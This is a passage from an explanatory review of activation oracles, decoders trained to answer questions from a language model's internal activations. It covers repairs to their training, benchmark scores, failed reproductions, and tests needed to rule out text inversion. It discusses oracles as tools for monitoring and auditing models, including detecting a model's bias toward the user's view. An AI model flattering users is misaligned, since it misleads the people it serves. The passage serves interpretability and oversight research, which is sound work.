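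Their replacement starts from reasoning that the subject model, Qwen3-8B, wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, which the oracle must answer from the activations of the first part. Sonnet has instructions to choose questions that the text of the first part doesn't answer but its activations plausibly might.

The label therefore describes what the subject model went on to do rather than what it was told to do. But Sonnet has no access to the activations and can only guess what they contain. If Qwen's next step was not yet determined at the split, the question trains the oracle to guess, the fault Bauer and colleagues found in LatentQA.

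The other three repairs are simpler:

- **More layers and positions.** The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers, around 60% to 70% of the way through the model, and from a random selection of positions. The original received one layer at a time.
- **The model's own text.** For the task of predicting neighbouring text, Qwen's reasoning replaces web pages.
- **Stronger injection.** The activation enters at twice the strength, so $h' = h + 2\lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$. In the earlier example with $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 20)$, the result is (3, 14) instead of (3, 9).

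Bauer and colleagues built AObench to measure the effect. Its 11 tests include most of the tasks from the March trials, along with the Taboo secret words and predictions of how the model would answer if interrupted. One test feeds the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. AObench also has a task named PersonaQA, but its questions are about the system prompt, not fine-tuned facts.

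The overall score, adjusted for chance, rose from 0.244 with the original recipe to 0.435 with all four repairs. The new conversations alone raised it to 0.310, and the model's own text alone raised it to 0.274. Using five layers added about 0.05. The score for not making things up rose from 69% to 85%, and the specificity score rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the improvements in everyday use substantial. That assessment seems right, if modest for a score that rose by more than three-quarters. The improved oracles still score only 0.21 for specificity and frequently invent things. The gain may also be smaller on other material, because the new training data and the benchmark both rely heavily on Qwen's written reasoning. Oracles that the researchers trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

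They also argue that earlier tests had underrated the original oracle. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives 50% accuracy on questions split evenly between "Yes" and "No", but the probabilities behind those answers can still be informative. On a task about detecting bias toward the user's view, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83. This can't fully explain the weak result in March, because that score of 0.60 was already an AUC. The March trial had only 20 examples and used a larger model, so the two results may not conflict.

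The number of activations also affects the oracle's score. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score is slightly higher than Qwen3-8B's own score from the full text. But more activations also make it easier to reconstruct the text, so the improvement doesn't show what information the oracle used.

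To filter out invented answers, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking ten times and trusting only answers that mostly agree. On Taboo, 47% of single answers were correct. At least eight of ten answers agreed in only 19% of cases, but in those cases 94% were correct. This check is easy and useful against random guesses, but it would not catch an oracle that answers 10 or 12 to every sum, because those answers agree with one another.

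### Trouble reproducing LatentQA

Checking these claims independently requires software that others can run. Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026), in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, wanted to compare LatentQA with their own method, which turns scientific papers into small sets of model weights that a user can question. They reported in September 2026 that they could not reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint, but they don't say what went wrong.

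They give no scores for it and draw no conclusion about trained decoders. As they point out, a broken baseline would have looked the same as the result they hoped for. They instead used an untrained method similar to Patchscopes, which did poorly, but that is little evidence about LatentQA.

Others have had more success. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports results consistent with the original from a new decoder trained with LatentQA's code, after minimal changes. Its average on the six factual tasks was 64%, compared with 70% in Pan and colleagues' paper, which used a slightly older Llama. Karvonen and colleagues also trained working decoders on the LatentQA data with their own code. The failure in September was therefore probably due to the released files rather than the method, but it means a newcomer can't count on reproducing the published results.

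Scores for untrained decoders can also depend on how the decoder is run. When the same researchers ran Patchscopes on one input at a time instead of spreading the work over several chips, its average on the six tasks rose from 38% to 49%. That difference is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

### What a convincing test must rule out

Text inversion is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the text an oracle might recover includes everything that came before the activations. Giving the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts rules out answers based on those tokens alone, but not answers based on earlier words, which attention may have carried forward. The right comparison is a model that receives the whole preceding text and the same training as the oracle, but no activations.

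Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text-only model did about as well as the oracle. They are not confident enough in the run to call it strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information and help audit a model that differs from the oracle, but reading the text would be just as good for monitoring a model's ordinary work.

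Some tests avoid the problem because the answer does not appear in any text. Examples are the Taboo words and the concepts that Huang and colleagues injected while Llama read "Hi." The decoder could still answer correctly from its own knowledge or by a lucky guess. Decoders from another model family, which might help separate the decoder's knowledge from the subject model's, barely work so far. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports that Ministral, trained to read Llama's activations, averaged 8% on the six factual tasks.

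One proposed test is to find questions that the subject model and the decoder would answer differently, then check whether the subject model's activations change the decoder's answer. Fine-tuning can create such cases. Suppose one copy of a model learns that Maria Silva's favorite game is mancala and another learns that it is chess. Both copies read "My name is Maria Silva", and a decoder trained on neither copy answers the same question about each. The text and the decoder's knowledge are the same in both cases, so if the decoder's answers match what each copy learned, over many such people, only the activations can explain the match.

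A failure on this test would mean little without evidence that the activations encode the fact. That evidence could come from a probe trained on enough other people, or from recording the activations just as the subject model is about to name the game. PersonaQA lacked a strong check of this kind, so its scores of zero are hard to interpret.
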